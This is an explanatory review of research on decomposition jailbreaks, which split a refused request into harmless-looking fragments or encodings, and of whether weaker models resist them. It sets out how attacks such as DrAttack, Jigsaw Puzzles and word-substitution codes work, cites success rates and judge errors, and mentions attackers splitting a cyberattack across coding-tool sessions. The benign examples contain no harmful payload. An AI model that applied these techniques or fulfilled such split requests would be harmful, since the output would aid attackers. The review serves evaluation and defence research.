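# Model capability and decomposition jailbreaks: do weaker language models fail to reassemble split requests?

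## What is a decomposition attack, and what must the target model do for it to work?

A decomposition attack is an attempt to get harmful help from a language model by splitting a request it would refuse into parts that look harmless alone. The attacker hopes that the model will accept the parts. Attackers already use this method outside the laboratory. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, disclosed in November 2025. The attackers had broken a cyberattack into phases and subtasks and spread them over several interactions with the company's coding tool.

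Researchers disagree about which models are most vulnerable to decomposition attacks. Some argue that weak models are safe only because they cannot reassemble the split request, so their answers miss the point. Others argue that weak models are more vulnerable because they can reassemble the request well enough but fail to recognise that the result is harmful.

A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of it. After this stage, it has no particular tendency to avoid producing dangerous text, so developers train it further. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common method, people rate the model's answers, and training shifts the model towards answers like those rated highly. Safety training is the part of this further training that teaches the model to decline harmful requests, and a reply that does so is called a *refusal*. Companies often add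 filters, which are separate programs that screen the user's messages and the model's replies.

A *jailbreak* is an attack that gets forbidden content out of a model despite its safeguards. According to the December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), the institute's testers found a jailbreak for every system they examined, and each one worked across a range of malicious requests.

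The usual measure of a jailbreak is its *attack success rate*, the share of attempts that yield a harmful answer. Another language model now usually judges the answers, and the threshold for success differs between studies. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) had a model score each response from 1 to 5 and counted only a 5 as a success. Kothamasu and her co-authors' benchmark gives tasks to agents, which are models that operate software tools, and counts a success only when the finished task passes every check.

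The measured gap between two models can also depend on whether success is counted per attempt or per question. *Jigsaw Puzzles* (Yang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) reports both the share of attempts that succeed and the share of questions on which at least one of five attempts succeeds. If an attack works on 25% of attempts against one model and 60% against another, and the attempts are independent, then five attempts will succeed at least once on 76% of questions for the first model and 99% for the second. The gap narrows from 35 percentage points to 23.

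### Where the pieces come back together

One way to split a harmless question such as "How do I keep a sourdough starter alive in a cold kitchen?" is to break the sentence into fragments. (A starter is the live culture that makes the dough rise.) The user sends "cold kitchen", "sourdough starter" and "keep alive" separately and asks the model to answer the question they form. No fragment is a request on its own, so the model has to reconstruct the question before it can answer. This step is *reassembly inside the model*. A model that gets it wrong may write fluently about keeping houseplants alive in a cold kitchen instead.

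The other way is to split the task. For example, a user might ask in three separate chats at what temperature yeast is most active, how often a starter needs fresh flour, and how long a starter keeps in the fridge. Each question can be answered fully on its own. The user then combines the answers, or gives them to a second model to combine, which is *reassembly outside the model*. The target model, the one under attack, never receives the original question and has nothing to put together. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a robotics project divided into questions about battery chemistry, motor torque and sensor calibration.

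The literature uses "decomposition attack" both for attacks in which the target model reassembles the split request and for those in which the attacker combines the answers himself, which causes a good deal of confusion. A weak model's failure to reassemble the request could protect only against the first kind. The usual success rate is also a poor measure of the second kind. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024) object in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks* that this rate is based on whether the model gives a forbidden answer, when an attacker can learn what he wants from answers that are all permissible. They measure what the attacker has learned instead.

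Splitting the sentence has been used as a jailbreak for longer. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) believed the attack they presented in *DrAttack* was the first strong one of this kind, after some earlier attempts by others had shown little success. Their program split a harmful request into grammatical phrases, separating a verb from its object so that each was neutral alone. This made Llama 2 and Vicuna, two families of openly available models, much less likely to produce the opening words of a refusal.

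Splitting the request also destroyed its meaning, which the target model still had to recover. Li and colleagues could not tell the model to rebuild the request, because a model that did so openly would recognise it and refuse. Instead, they gave the model harmless examples with the same structure, which led it to connect the phrases as it answered. Human graders judged 80% of the attacks on GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, to be successful.

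The difficulty that Li and colleagues had to get round arises in every attack where the target model reassembles the request itself. The target must recover the request well enough to answer it, but anything that makes recovery easier may also make the harm easier to recognise.

### Two predictions about weaker models

The first prediction is that weaker models are safer because they can't keep track of several fragments and join them correctly, so they answer a different question and the answer is useless. The claim goes back to a remark by Yang and colleagues about the least capable model in their tests. If this is right, the protection is accidental, and a developer who improves a small model's reasoning will remove it without changing the safety training.

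The second prediction is that weaker models are less safe, since a model may work out what a request says without recognising it as harmful. Fu and colleagues designed their experiments around this distinction, testing separately whether a model retrieves the fragments, combines them into an objective, and refuses that objective. In the written reasoning of GPT-oss-20b, a fairly small open model from OpenAI, they found many cases where the model had combined the fragments but did not recognise the result as harmful. This shows that the gap exists in one model, but not that it is wider in weaker models, as the prediction requires.

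The predictions therefore differ on whether models become able to recombine a split request before they can recognize disguised harm. If recognition requires more capability, some models will be able to rebuild the request but not see the problem with it, and these will be the most vulnerable to the attack. If the two abilities arrive together, no models will be in that position. In either case, some models will be too weak to rebuild the request at all, and the first prediction could be correct for them.

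Descriptions of these attacks can obscure which failure they mean. *Text is All You Need for Vision-Language Model Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack on models that read images as well as text. The undivided request consistently failed, and dividing it into three pieces gave the highest success rate. The paper attributes this to the model failing to reassemble the harmless-looking pieces and recognise their joint meaning. Failure to reassemble therefore appears to expose the model instead of protecting it, the reverse of the first prediction, but this explanation treats two different failures as one. If the model answers each piece separately and the reader combines the answers, the model has reassembled nothing, and the attack belongs with the three chats about yeast. If the model gives a single answer that fits the whole request, it must have connected the pieces somehow and failed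 only to recognise what they meant together.

### What a success rate is made of

A single success rate cannot decide between these stories, because a model can score low for quite different reasons. It helps to write the rate as a product of three others:

success = r × c × a

Here r is the *recovery rate*, the share of trials in which the target works out the intended request. *Compliance given recovery*, c, is the share of those recovered requests that the target tries to fulfil. Finally, a is the chance that the resulting answer is usable, meaning correct and complete enough to serve the attacker's purpose.

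Each rate counts only the trials that passed the previous stage, so the product is exact even if the stages are not independent. It becomes an estimate if a researcher takes r from a different set of trials. The natural source is a *benign control*, a harmless request split in the same way as the harmful one. The model has no reason to refuse a harmless request, so a wrong answer suggests failed recovery or poor knowledge of the subject. Fu and colleagues built such a control for each of their harmful requests. Using r from the control assumes that a model recovers harmless and harmful requests equally well, which is plausible but hard to check.

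The table compares three invented models. In 1,000 trials, the small model recovers 500 of the split requests, tries to fulfil 450 of those and gives 270 usable answers, a success rate of 0.27. The middle model recovers most requests and refuses few of them. The large model recovers almost all of them, but its safety training makes it refuse four in five. The last two columns include the effect of the judge's mistakes.

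| Invented model | r | c | a | True success | Added by judge's error (f = 0.3) | Apparent success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.42 |
| Middle | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.03 | 0.61 |
| Large | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.003 | 0.19 |

The attack succeeds most often on the mid-sized model. Even with accurate measurements, a researcher would conclude that weaker models are safer after testing only the small and mid-sized models, and the opposite after testing only the mid-sized and large ones.

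Real measurements show the same ambiguity. To check how hard their tasks were, Kothamasu and colleagues gave 253 harmful tasks, unsplit, to a version of the small model Llama 3.1 8B with its refusals stripped out. It refused none of the tasks and completed none of them. Six safety-trained agents refused between 88% and 96% of the same tasks and completed at most 2.8%. The success rates are nearly the same, but the stripped model has a c of 1 and an a close to zero, while the six agents have a low c. Results from many studies can't separate c from a. For example, the "safety ratio" that Fu and colleagues report is the share of responses marked below 5, so it counts firm refusals, feeble attempts and off-topic answers all as safe.

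The judge's mistakes matter because they fall unevenly. A model that misreads a split request may still pick up its general topic and produce something that sounds sinister, and a careless judge will count it. Let f be the rate at which the judge wrongly counts answers to the wrong question as harmful. The measured rate is then

apparent success = r × c × a + (1 − r) × f

The new term grows as recovery gets worse, so it inflates the scores of the models that should be safe according to the first prediction. With f at 0.3, the small model in the table rises from 0.27 to 0.42, while the large one hardly changes. The three models stay in the same order here, but they won't always. If the small model's recovery rate were 0.1, its true success would fall to 0.05, well below the large model's 0.19, but its apparent success would be 0.32, making it look more dangerous than the large model.

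The formula leaves out other errors, such as a judge who misses a harmful answer or credits a useless one. Li and colleagues had both people and a GPT model grade the results for DrAttack, and the two sets of grades differed in both directions. On Vicuna, the GPT judge accepted fewer attacks than the people did, which Li and colleagues blame on the disclaimers that some models append to harmful content. On Llama 2 it accepted more, 50% against 37% for the smaller version and 62% against 44% for the larger, which disclaimers do not explain. The rates do not show whether those extra acceptances were answers to the wrong question, but differences of 13 and 18 points are large enough to create or hide a trend across model sizes.

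The same accounting gives the condition under which success rises with capability. Call the less capable model 1 and the more capable model 2. Success goes up only if the proportional gains in r and a, multiplied together, exceed the proportional fall in c:

(r₂ / r₁) × (a₂ / a₁) > c₁ / c₂

From the small model to the middle one, the left side is 1.8 × 1.33, or 2.4, which is larger than the right side, 1.125, so success rises. From the middle model to the large one, the left side is 1.31 and the right side is 4, so success falls.

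The left side can grow only so far, because neither r nor a can exceed 1. The middle model's r × a is already 0.72, so even a successor that recovered every request and answered perfectly would raise it by a factor of only 1.39. Any successor with a c below about 0.58 will therefore be harder to attack, however capable it is. Among weak models, r and a have far more room to grow, and their growth can easily outweigh a modest improvement in refusals.

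Attack success may not peak at intermediate capability. If safety training does not improve with capability, success rises and then levels off. If the split is so easy that even small models can undo it, r starts near 1 and the effect described in the first prediction almost disappears. The result therefore depends on how hard the puzzle is as well as on the models. When the attacker does the reassembling, the target's r no longer matters. Success then depends on whether the target answers the separate subquestions and how good its answers are. Liao and colleagues observe that a firm refusal leaves the attacker little to combine.

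### Capability, size and safety training

"Weaker" can mean less capable, smaller, or less thoroughly trained to refuse, and these properties often don't occur together.

*Capability* is what a model can do, which researchers measure with benchmarks. It drives r and a. *Size* is the number of parameters, the adjustable values that training sets. It indicates capability fairly well within one model family, where the developer has used much the same data and methods throughout, but poorly across families. The parameter count can also mislead because some models use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Qwen3-Coder-30B, which Kothamasu and colleagues tested, has 30 billion parameters, of which only 3.3 billion are active at a time. The quality of *safety training* mainly affects c and depends on how much the developer chose to invest in it.

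Model size alone was a poor predictor of success in the DrAttack results. By human grading, the attack succeeded on 98% of attempts against the Vicuna model with 7 billion parameters and 80% against the one with 13 billion. For Llama 2 models of the same sizes, the rates were 37% and 44%. The larger model was safer in the Vicuna family and slightly less safe in the Llama 2 family, but both differences were much smaller than the 61-point gap between the families at 7 billion parameters. Two models per family are too few to establish either trend as a general rule.

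More capable models have so far been only slightly more resistant to jailbreaks, according to *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of AISI's testing team. Davies recalls the early hope, which many people shared, that smarter models would understand the situation well enough not to give harmful answers. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. The correlation was positive but weak (R² = 0.097), with GPQA scores accounting for about a tenth of the variation in robustness. Targeted investment made far more difference. An expert took 10 minutes to break one leading system and more than seven hours to break another released six months later.

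A single model can also have different values of c for different topics. Davies describes a model that took his team around five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse and around ten minutes for other harmful topics. The model's size and general capability were the same in both cases, and only the amount of protection differed. Two versions of xAI's Grok show a similar pattern. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) looked for jailbreaks with a success rate above 75% in at least one of five dangerous domains. Their expert-guided search found ten in biology against Grok 4.3 and none against Grok 4.5, but in each of the other four domains it found about as many against Grok 4.5 as against Grok 4.3, or more.

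Safeguards differ even more between companies than between versions. In tests from July 2026, Timm and colleagues put the average cost of finding one such jailbreak by random search at about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and they estimate that the cost of breaking these flagship models varies more than a hundredfold. Their attacks used many kinds of fixed prompts and did not specifically test decomposition, so the figures are not evidence about r.

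Comparing a weak model with a strong one can therefore be misleading. If developers put more safety work into their flagships than into their small models, the small ones will look easier to jailbreak even if capability plays no part. The weak correlation that AISI found is also hard to interpret, because an attack succeeds only if the model both understands it and doesn't refuse. If more capable models understood attacks better but also refused them more often, the two effects could roughly cancel and leave the success rate nearly flat.

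## Where does the claim about weaker models come from, and how strong is its evidence?

The claim that weaker models resist split requests by accident comes from a few sentences about GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, in the *Jigsaw Puzzles* paper of October 2024. Yang and colleagues at Monash University wanted to show that a simple attack spread over several turns of conversation could defeat the leading models of the day. They tested it on five models, including GPT-4o-mini, but did not set out to compare weak models with strong ones.

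Their program sends the fragments of a harmful question one per turn. The milder version keeps each sensitive word whole, as its own fragment, while the full version splits the sensitive words too.

The team started from a published set of 500 forbidden questions. They dropped requests for legal, medical and financial advice, then removed near-duplicates and unrealistic questions by hand, which left 189 on subjects such as fraud, malware and invasion of privacy. They made five attempts at each question, or 945 per model, and averaged the results over three runs of the whole experiment. The other four models were GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. The team used Llama Guard 3, another Meta model, to classify the answers as safe or unsafe.

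When the researchers asked the questions plainly, they got a harmful answer on 12.59% of attempts from Llama 3.1 70B and on less than 4% from each of the other models. With the full attack, they got a harmful answer at least once in five attempts for an average of 93.76% of the questions. They also tried the attack's instructions with the question left whole and with the question split at every word. The table gives the success rate per attempt, in percent.

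| Model | Attack's instructions, question whole | Split at every word | Sensitive words sent separately | Sensitive words also split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 91.64 | 90.69 | 93.63 | 93.65 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.73 | 83.63 | 79.93 | 86.88 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 61.62 | 78.38 | 84.66 | 86.63 |
| GPT-4o | 6.56 | 41.94 | 54.74 | 66.81 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37.81 | 28.22 | 44.51 | 52.70 |

Yang and colleagues made the remark about capability to try to explain an odd result from GPT-4o-mini. When the program also split the sensitive words, the model's success rate per attempt rose from 84.66% to 86.63%, but its success rate per question fell from 97.88% to 95.77%. Both rates rose on the other four models. Yang and colleagues reasoned that the attack relies on a model's memory of the conversation and its ability to reason, and that the extra splitting demands more of both. GPT-4o-mini, which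 they call "a relatively less capable model", often failed to put the fragments together and gave an irrelevant answer.

### A difference of four questions

The fall in the rate per question amounts to about 4 questions out of 189. On average, GPT-4o-mini resisted all five attempts on 4 questions in the milder version and on 8 in the full one. Yang and colleagues report averages without the spread between runs, so it is hard to tell whether this difference exceeds the normal variation between runs of the same version. The result also depends on how the requests are split and sent. In a variant that cut the sensitive words at different points, GPT-4o-mini resisted all five attempts on 6 questions. When all the fragments arrived in a single message, the extra splitting raised GPT-4o-mini's rate per question by almost 11 points and lowered GPT-4o's by 3.5.

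Results sometimes reverse depending on how attempts are counted. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks on three open models and found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts reversed the ranking of two of them. For GPT-4o-mini, though, the figures give some indication of where the failures occurred.

All five attempts failed on 8 of the 189 questions. If the attempts were independent and the questions equally hard, a success rate of 86.63% per attempt would give each question a 0.1337^5 chance of five failures, or about 0.00004. The expected number of such questions would be 0.008. The actual number was about a thousand times as high, so the failures must have been concentrated on particular questions.

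The published rates imply that about 126 of the 945 attempts failed in the full version. The 8 unbroken questions account for 40 of those failures, and the other 86 were spread over 905 attempts, a failure rate of 9.5%. In the milder version, about 145 attempts failed, 20 of them on the 4 unbroken questions, which leaves a failure rate of 13.5% on the rest. Splitting the sensitive words therefore made most questions easier to break, but left about four more unbroken after five attempts.

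This is roughly what we would expect if Yang and colleagues are right. If GPT-4o-mini cannot rejoin a certain word, every attempt at that question will fail for the same reason. But the same pattern could appear if a model refuses certain topics every time, or if a faithful answer is not harmful. For example, one question in the original set asks how to produce adult content commercially, which is legal in many countries, so a judge might rate a good answer harmless on every attempt.

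Such clusters also appear in models other than the weakest. Judging by GPT-4o's rate per attempt, every attempt should have failed on fewer than one question, but this happened on 20. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, the expected number was 4 or 5 and the actual number was about 29. Yang and colleagues describe both models as relatively safe and do not suggest that either had trouble with the fragments.

Yang and colleagues analysed GPT-4o-mini's responses and concluded that failed reassembly was "often" the reason for its failures, but they give no numbers and ran no benign control. Counting refusals, irrelevant answers, and relevant but harmless answers separately would settle much of the question.

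Their side experiments give the explanation some support. When they let GPT-4o-mini write out the joined question before answering, its success rate per question recovered to 97.35%, regaining three of the four questions it had lost. In another experiment, they replaced refusals that came before the end of the exchange with a neutral reply and carried on. GPT-4o's success rate per attempt rose from 66.81% to 86.28%, while GPT-4o-mini's rose only from 86.63% to 88.01%. Early refusals thus explain more than half of GPT-4o's failures but only about a tenth of GPT-4o-mini's.

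Most of GPT-4o-mini's failures must have had some other cause. Failed reassembly is a reasonable candidate, but the model may instead have refused at the end. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate hardly moved in this experiment either, rising by less than two points, and it is one of the two models Yang and colleagues single out for their defences.

### GPT-4o-mini beside the stronger models

Even if GPT-4o-mini failed to reassemble some questions, this gave it little protection. The fairest comparison is with GPT-4o, a larger model from the same company. The full attack succeeded on 86.63% of attempts against the small model and 66.81% against the large one, a gap of nearly 20 points in the opposite direction from what the claim implies. When the researchers removed the early refusals, the gap shrank to less than two points. The larger model seems to have been safer mainly because it refused more.

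The formula success = r × c × a also limits how much failed reassembly can explain. If the judge was right, a success rate of 87% means that GPT-4o-mini recovered at least 87% of the requests, so reassembly failed in at most 13% of attempts.

GPT-4's result is almost no evidence of how well it reassembles fragments, although the result appears to fit the claim because GPT-4 is a stronger model and the attack broke it more often. The full attack succeeded on 93.65% of attempts, and its instructions alone, with the question left whole, succeeded on 91.64%, so splitting added only two points. On GPT-4o, however, splitting the question and its sensitive words raised the rate from 6.56% to 66.81%.

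Splitting a question at every word is a harder test of memory because it produces the most fragments. Yang and colleagues found that models given this many turns sometimes answered only part of the question or failed to join the pieces. Compared with the milder version of the attack, the success rate fell by 16 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro, 13 on GPT-4o, 6 on GPT-4o-mini and 3 on GPT-4, but rose by 4 on Llama 3.1 70B. On Gemini, the success rate was 28.22%, lower than the 37.81% for the unsplit question.

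The success rate dropped at least twice as much on two stronger models as on GPT-4o-mini. If losing track of fragments were mainly a weakness of less capable models, GPT-4o-mini should have had the largest drop. Some of the stronger models' failures may have been refusals, since the sensitive words had not been split. Even so, an awkward puzzle can evidently lower the success rate on a strong model too.

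### Answers to part of the question

All of these results depend on Llama Guard 3's verdicts, which were least reliable for the model that the claim is about. To check the verdicts, Yang and colleagues drew 500 responses at random, scored them themselves, and had a GPT-4 judge score them too. They labelled a response harmful only if both scores reached a threshold. They then measured Llama Guard 3's agreement with these labels using Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

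Kappa was 0.747 overall and 0.830 for GPT-4o, but only 0.551 for GPT-4o-mini. Yang and colleagues think that GPT-4o-mini sometimes based its answers on only some of the fragments and that Llama Guard 3 counted those answers as harmful. Kappa also tends to be low when nearly all the answers fall into one class, but that can't be the whole explanation, because the attack had almost the same success rate on Llama 3.1 70B, where kappa was 0.717.

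*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports the same kind of mistake by a guard model. When researchers altered a Llama model's internal workings until it became unstable, Llama Guard often flagged the resulting nonsense as unsafe. A classifier from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful test requests, did better because it is instructed to discard irrelevant answers.

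These errors could have inflated the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini from about 71% to 87%. That estimate uses the kappa of 0.551 and assumes that every disagreement was a harmless answer that Llama Guard 3 counted as harmful, and that the sample had the same success rate as the full experiment. The same calculation lowers the rate for GPT-4o from 67% to about 59%. GPT-4o-mini would still be easier to break, but by 12 points instead of 20. The estimate is rough because 500 responses shared among five models leave only about 100 for each.

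The judge's errors also make the rate per question a poor measure of failed reassembly, because a question counts as broken if the judge wrongly accepts even one of five attempts. If the judge accepts 20% of irrelevant answers, a question that the model never reassembles still has a 67% chance of counting as broken. GPT-4o-mini withstood 8 questions, but at that error rate it could have failed to reassemble about 24. Yang and colleagues may therefore have underestimated the effect they described.

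### The same attack on smaller models

The later version of the paper, published in 2025 at COLM, a conference on language models, does not appear to add a weaker model. Yang and colleagues name the same five models in the abstract and report the same 189 questions and average of 93.76%. They add more benchmarks and defences.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *SEMA*, though for a different purpose. They trained a model to write attacks that unfold over several turns, and reran the Jigsaw Puzzles attack for comparison. Their targets included two much smaller models, Llama 3.1 8B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-3B, which have 8 billion and 3 billion parameters. They made one attempt at each of the 520 requests in AdvBench, another standard collection of harmful requests, and scored the results in four ways.

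The most lenient method checks that a reply contains no stock refusal phrase. Qwen3Guard is a guard model that classifies replies as safe, controversial or unsafe. The HarmBench classifier is stricter, and the strictest judge is GPT-4o-mini, which checks whether the reply satisfies the request. The table shows the percentage of split requests that each method counted as a success.

| Target model | No refusal phrase | Qwen3Guard | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o-mini as judge |
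|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 99.8 | 88.1 | 31.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.8 | 81.9 | 44.0 | 36.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 71.7 | 73.1 | 67.1 | 58.7 |
| GPT-4o | 2.7 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The choice of judge reverses the trend. With Qwen3Guard as the judge, the 3-billion-parameter model is the easiest of the four to break, but with the strictest judge, the attack works less than half as often on it as on GPT-4.1-mini. Both results come from the same attack on the same models, so a researcher who used only one of the judges could have published either conclusion about weaker models.

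Attack success rates often differ widely between scoring methods. Nguyen and colleagues found that attacks in little-used languages succeeded 96.0% of the time by keyword matching, but 2.7% of the time when a model judged the answers by a stricter standard. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) compared six evaluation methods and found that their agreement with people varied substantially, even though all six used the same underlying judge model. For a claim about irrelevant answers, the stricter judges are more reliable because they check whether the reply answers the request.

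By that standard, the 3-billion-parameter model largely fits the claim. It almost never refused, but more than three-quarters of its replies failed to satisfy the request. Feng and colleagues note that models attacked with Jigsaw Puzzles and similar methods may not fully understand the prompt, and so may do no harm even when they don't refuse.

A small model might also fail because it understands the request but can't write a good enough answer. Feng and colleagues' own attack makes this unlikely. It uses ordinary sentences, so the target has no fragments to join, and it succeeded on 79.9% of requests against the same small model, Qwen2.5-3B, when scored by the same strict judge. The model can evidently write answers that meet the judge's standard when the request is clear.

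Comparing the two attacks gives a rough estimate of the recovery rate, r. Among replies without a refusal phrase, the share that satisfied the strict judge depends mostly on answer quality for Feng and colleagues' attack, and on both recovery and quality for Jigsaw Puzzles. Dividing the Jigsaw Puzzles share by the share for Feng and colleagues' attack therefore gives an estimate of r, which is about 0.29 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.52 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.97 for GPT-4.1-mini.

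These figures are much stronger evidence for the claim than a difference of four questions, but still indirect. The wording of Feng and colleagues' attack may help a small model write a better answer, which would make r look too low. The three models come from three companies and differ in more than capability. There is again no benign control.

The small model usually failed to grasp what split requests were asking for, which made it safer than GPT-4.1-mini, but splitting still worked far better against it than asking openly. When Feng and colleagues sent it the same requests unsplit, 88% of its replies contained a refusal phrase, and the strict judge counted 0.6% of attempts as successes. Splitting the requests removed nearly all the refusals and raised the success rate to 22.9%.

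The two studies disagree most about GPT-4o. Yang and colleagues jailbroke it in 66.81% of attempts, while Feng and colleagues got a reply without a refusal phrase in only 2.7%. A lenient judge can't explain the gap, because even Qwen3Guard counted just 1.5% as successful. The teams used different questions, and Feng and colleagues used the cheaper GPT-4o-mini to choose and split the sensitive words, whereas Yang and colleagues used GPT-4 Turbo. OpenAI may also have changed GPT-4o between the studies.

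GPT-4o's place in the ranking depends on how often it refuses, which differed greatly between the two experiments. GPT-oss-20b also resisted the attack mostly by refusing. 90% of its replies contained a refusal phrase, and the strict judge counted 0.8% of attempts as successes. Among the models that seldom refused, the attack succeeded more often against more capable ones, but it succeeded less often against the two models that nearly always refused than against the 3-billion-parameter model that could not follow the question.

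## Do weaker models also fail on requests disguised in other ways?

Researchers who study encoded requests have counted how often models recover the original request, which neither Yang and colleagues nor Feng and colleagues did for split requests. The results on encoded requests are relevant here because a model has to decode a request before it can answer it.

An encoding rewrites a request so that it no longer reads as ordinary language. Some encodings swap letters for other symbols, and others replace the revealing words with unrelated ones and give the model a key. The attacker hopes that the model can decode the request but that its safety training, which mostly covers ordinary text and well-known codes, won't apply.

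Decoding is a different task from joining fragments. An encoded message usually contains the whole request in the right order, and the model applies a rule to each symbol or word. Fragments are already readable, but the model has to remember them across several turns and work out how they relate. Small errors also matter less in decoding. A sentence with three wrong letters is usually still clear enough to show its subject, whereas a model that misses the fragment "sourdough starter" is left with "cold kitchen" and "keep alive", which could be about almost anything.

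The two tasks have more in common than this suggests, because decoding text and joining fragments both rely on knowing which words tend to occur together. In *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability*, Handa, Zhang and colleagues (2024) asked GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to decode 20 harmless sentences in ten encodings. They then replaced the letters in each sentence with random characters and tried again. The rule for decoding was the same, but the average success rate dropped by 22.75%, because the models had been decoding partly by guessing likely words.

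### How often models understand the request

Gibbs, Kosak-Hine and colleagues (2024), in *Emerging Vulnerabilities in Frontier Models*, combined encoding with splitting. They took harmful requests from AdvBench, replaced the words that revealed the harm, and supplied a key for decoding them. Each model received the encoded request once in a single message and once over several turns, with the key given one entry at a time. The team labelled 382 cases by hand, recording whether the model had complied and whether it had understood the request. The table shows the percentage understood, starting with the model that understood the split version most often.

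| Model | Several turns | Single message | Change from splitting (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 87.1 | 93.5 | −6.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 87.0 | 93.5 | −6.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 83.3 | 72.2 | +11.1 |
| GPT-4 | 58.6 | 77.1 | −18.5 |
| GPT-4o | 56.5 | 52.2 | +4.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | 47.8 | 67.4 | −19.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 43.5 | 52.2 | −8.7 |
| GPT-3.5 | 16.7 | 25.0 | −8.3 |

Within each company's range, the weakest model understood the least. Splitting the message lowered Llama 3 8B's score by about 20 points and Llama 3 70B's by only 6.5, as the first prediction implies. But Claude 3 Sonnet did better with the split version, and GPT-4o did no better than the older GPT-4. With about 48 cases per model and one run of each prompt, sampling error alone can move a score near 50% by 7 points or more. The 39-point gap between the two Llama models on split messages is too large for sampling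 error to explain.

Across all eight models, the split version succeeded on 24.1% of all attempts and on 36.1% of those the model understood. For the single message, the rates were 21.0% and 28.7%. Part of the difference follows from the definitions, because an answer to an entirely harmless question counted as a failed attack, so excluding misunderstood requests mostly excludes failures. The two rates can still be used to estimate how often the models understood the split requests. If nearly all the successes came from requests that the model understood, the models understood about two-thirds of them (24.1 divided by 36.1).

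This estimate is shaky because Gibbs and colleagues labelled every refusal as a sign of understanding, and a model may refuse a message simply because it looks suspicious. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) tested a set of encodings on four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. With two of the encodings, the models decoded none of the harmless or harmful texts but refused nearly all of both. Under Gibbs and colleagues' labelling rule, those refusals would have counted as near-perfect comprehension. The high figures for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 70B may therefore include some requests that those models did not understand.

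The labels could also be wrong in the other direction, because an incomprehensible reply counted as a failure to understand. Some of the prompts asked for the reply in code as well, so a weak model could have read the question correctly and then garbled its answer.

Overall success rates can be misleading for prompts that ask for coded replies. Over several turns, these prompts succeeded 23.7% of the time, and prompts that allowed a reply in plain English succeeded 24.5% of the time. Among attempts labelled as understood, the rates were 54.1% and 26.7%. Dividing the overall rates by these, as before, gives comprehension rates of about 44% with coded replies and 92% without them. Asking for coded replies seems to have roughly halved the comprehension rate and doubled the attacker's success rate among understood attempts.

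Splitting requests made attacks less successful on the weakest model, GPT-3.5, and more successful on the strongest, Claude 3 Opus. On GPT-3.5, a third of the successful attacks worked only as a single message, and none worked only when split. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. When Gibbs and colleagues looked only at requests that a model had understood in both forms, the vast majority of attacks that worked in just one form worked in the split one. This suggests that splitting weakens refusals, but helps an attacker only if the model can understand the split request.

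*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* also tests an assumption behind benign controls, that a model recovers harmless and harmful requests equally well. Decoding rates for harmless and harmful text differed by at most 2 points in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding, and by 10 points in the other. Harmless requests are therefore a good stand-in for harmful ones, at least for small models and encoded text.

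### Codes that only some models can read

Handa and colleagues measured both how often models decoded disguised requests and how often the attacks succeeded. They encoded 50 requests from AdvBench, sent them to four models, and had GPT-4o-mini label each answer safe or unsafe. In the easiest code, they replaced words and gave the model the key. In a second code, they scrambled the spelling of each word. They also applied the second code on top of the first. The table gives the percentage of requests that each model decoded in full, followed by the percentage of its answers that GPT-4o-mini labeled unsafe.

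| Model | Easy code | Second code | Both codes together |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 / 40 | 94 / 40 | 92 / 78 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 92 / 66 | 8 / 66 | 2 / 24 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82 / 54 | 14 / 32 | 8 / 46 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 90 / 88 | 2 / 32 | 0 / 46 |

GPT-4o was the hardest of the four models to break with the easy code and the easiest to break with both codes together. Adding the second code hardly affected its ability to decode the requests, but the attack success rate rose from 40% to 78%, so it must have become much more willing to answer them. The other three models could no longer decode the requests, and all of them were safer than with the easy code. Testing only the double code would have supported the first prediction, and testing only the easy code would have supported the second.

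When Handa and colleagues tried several other double codes, GPT-4o also failed on the hardest one, decoding nothing and giving an unsafe answer 8% of the time.

The easy code allows the fairest comparison between the two Llama models, because both could read it. The small model decoded 90% of the requests and gave unsafe answers to 88%, while the large one decoded 82% and gave unsafe answers to 54%. Handa and colleagues note that when two models decode a code about equally well, the larger one tends to be safer.

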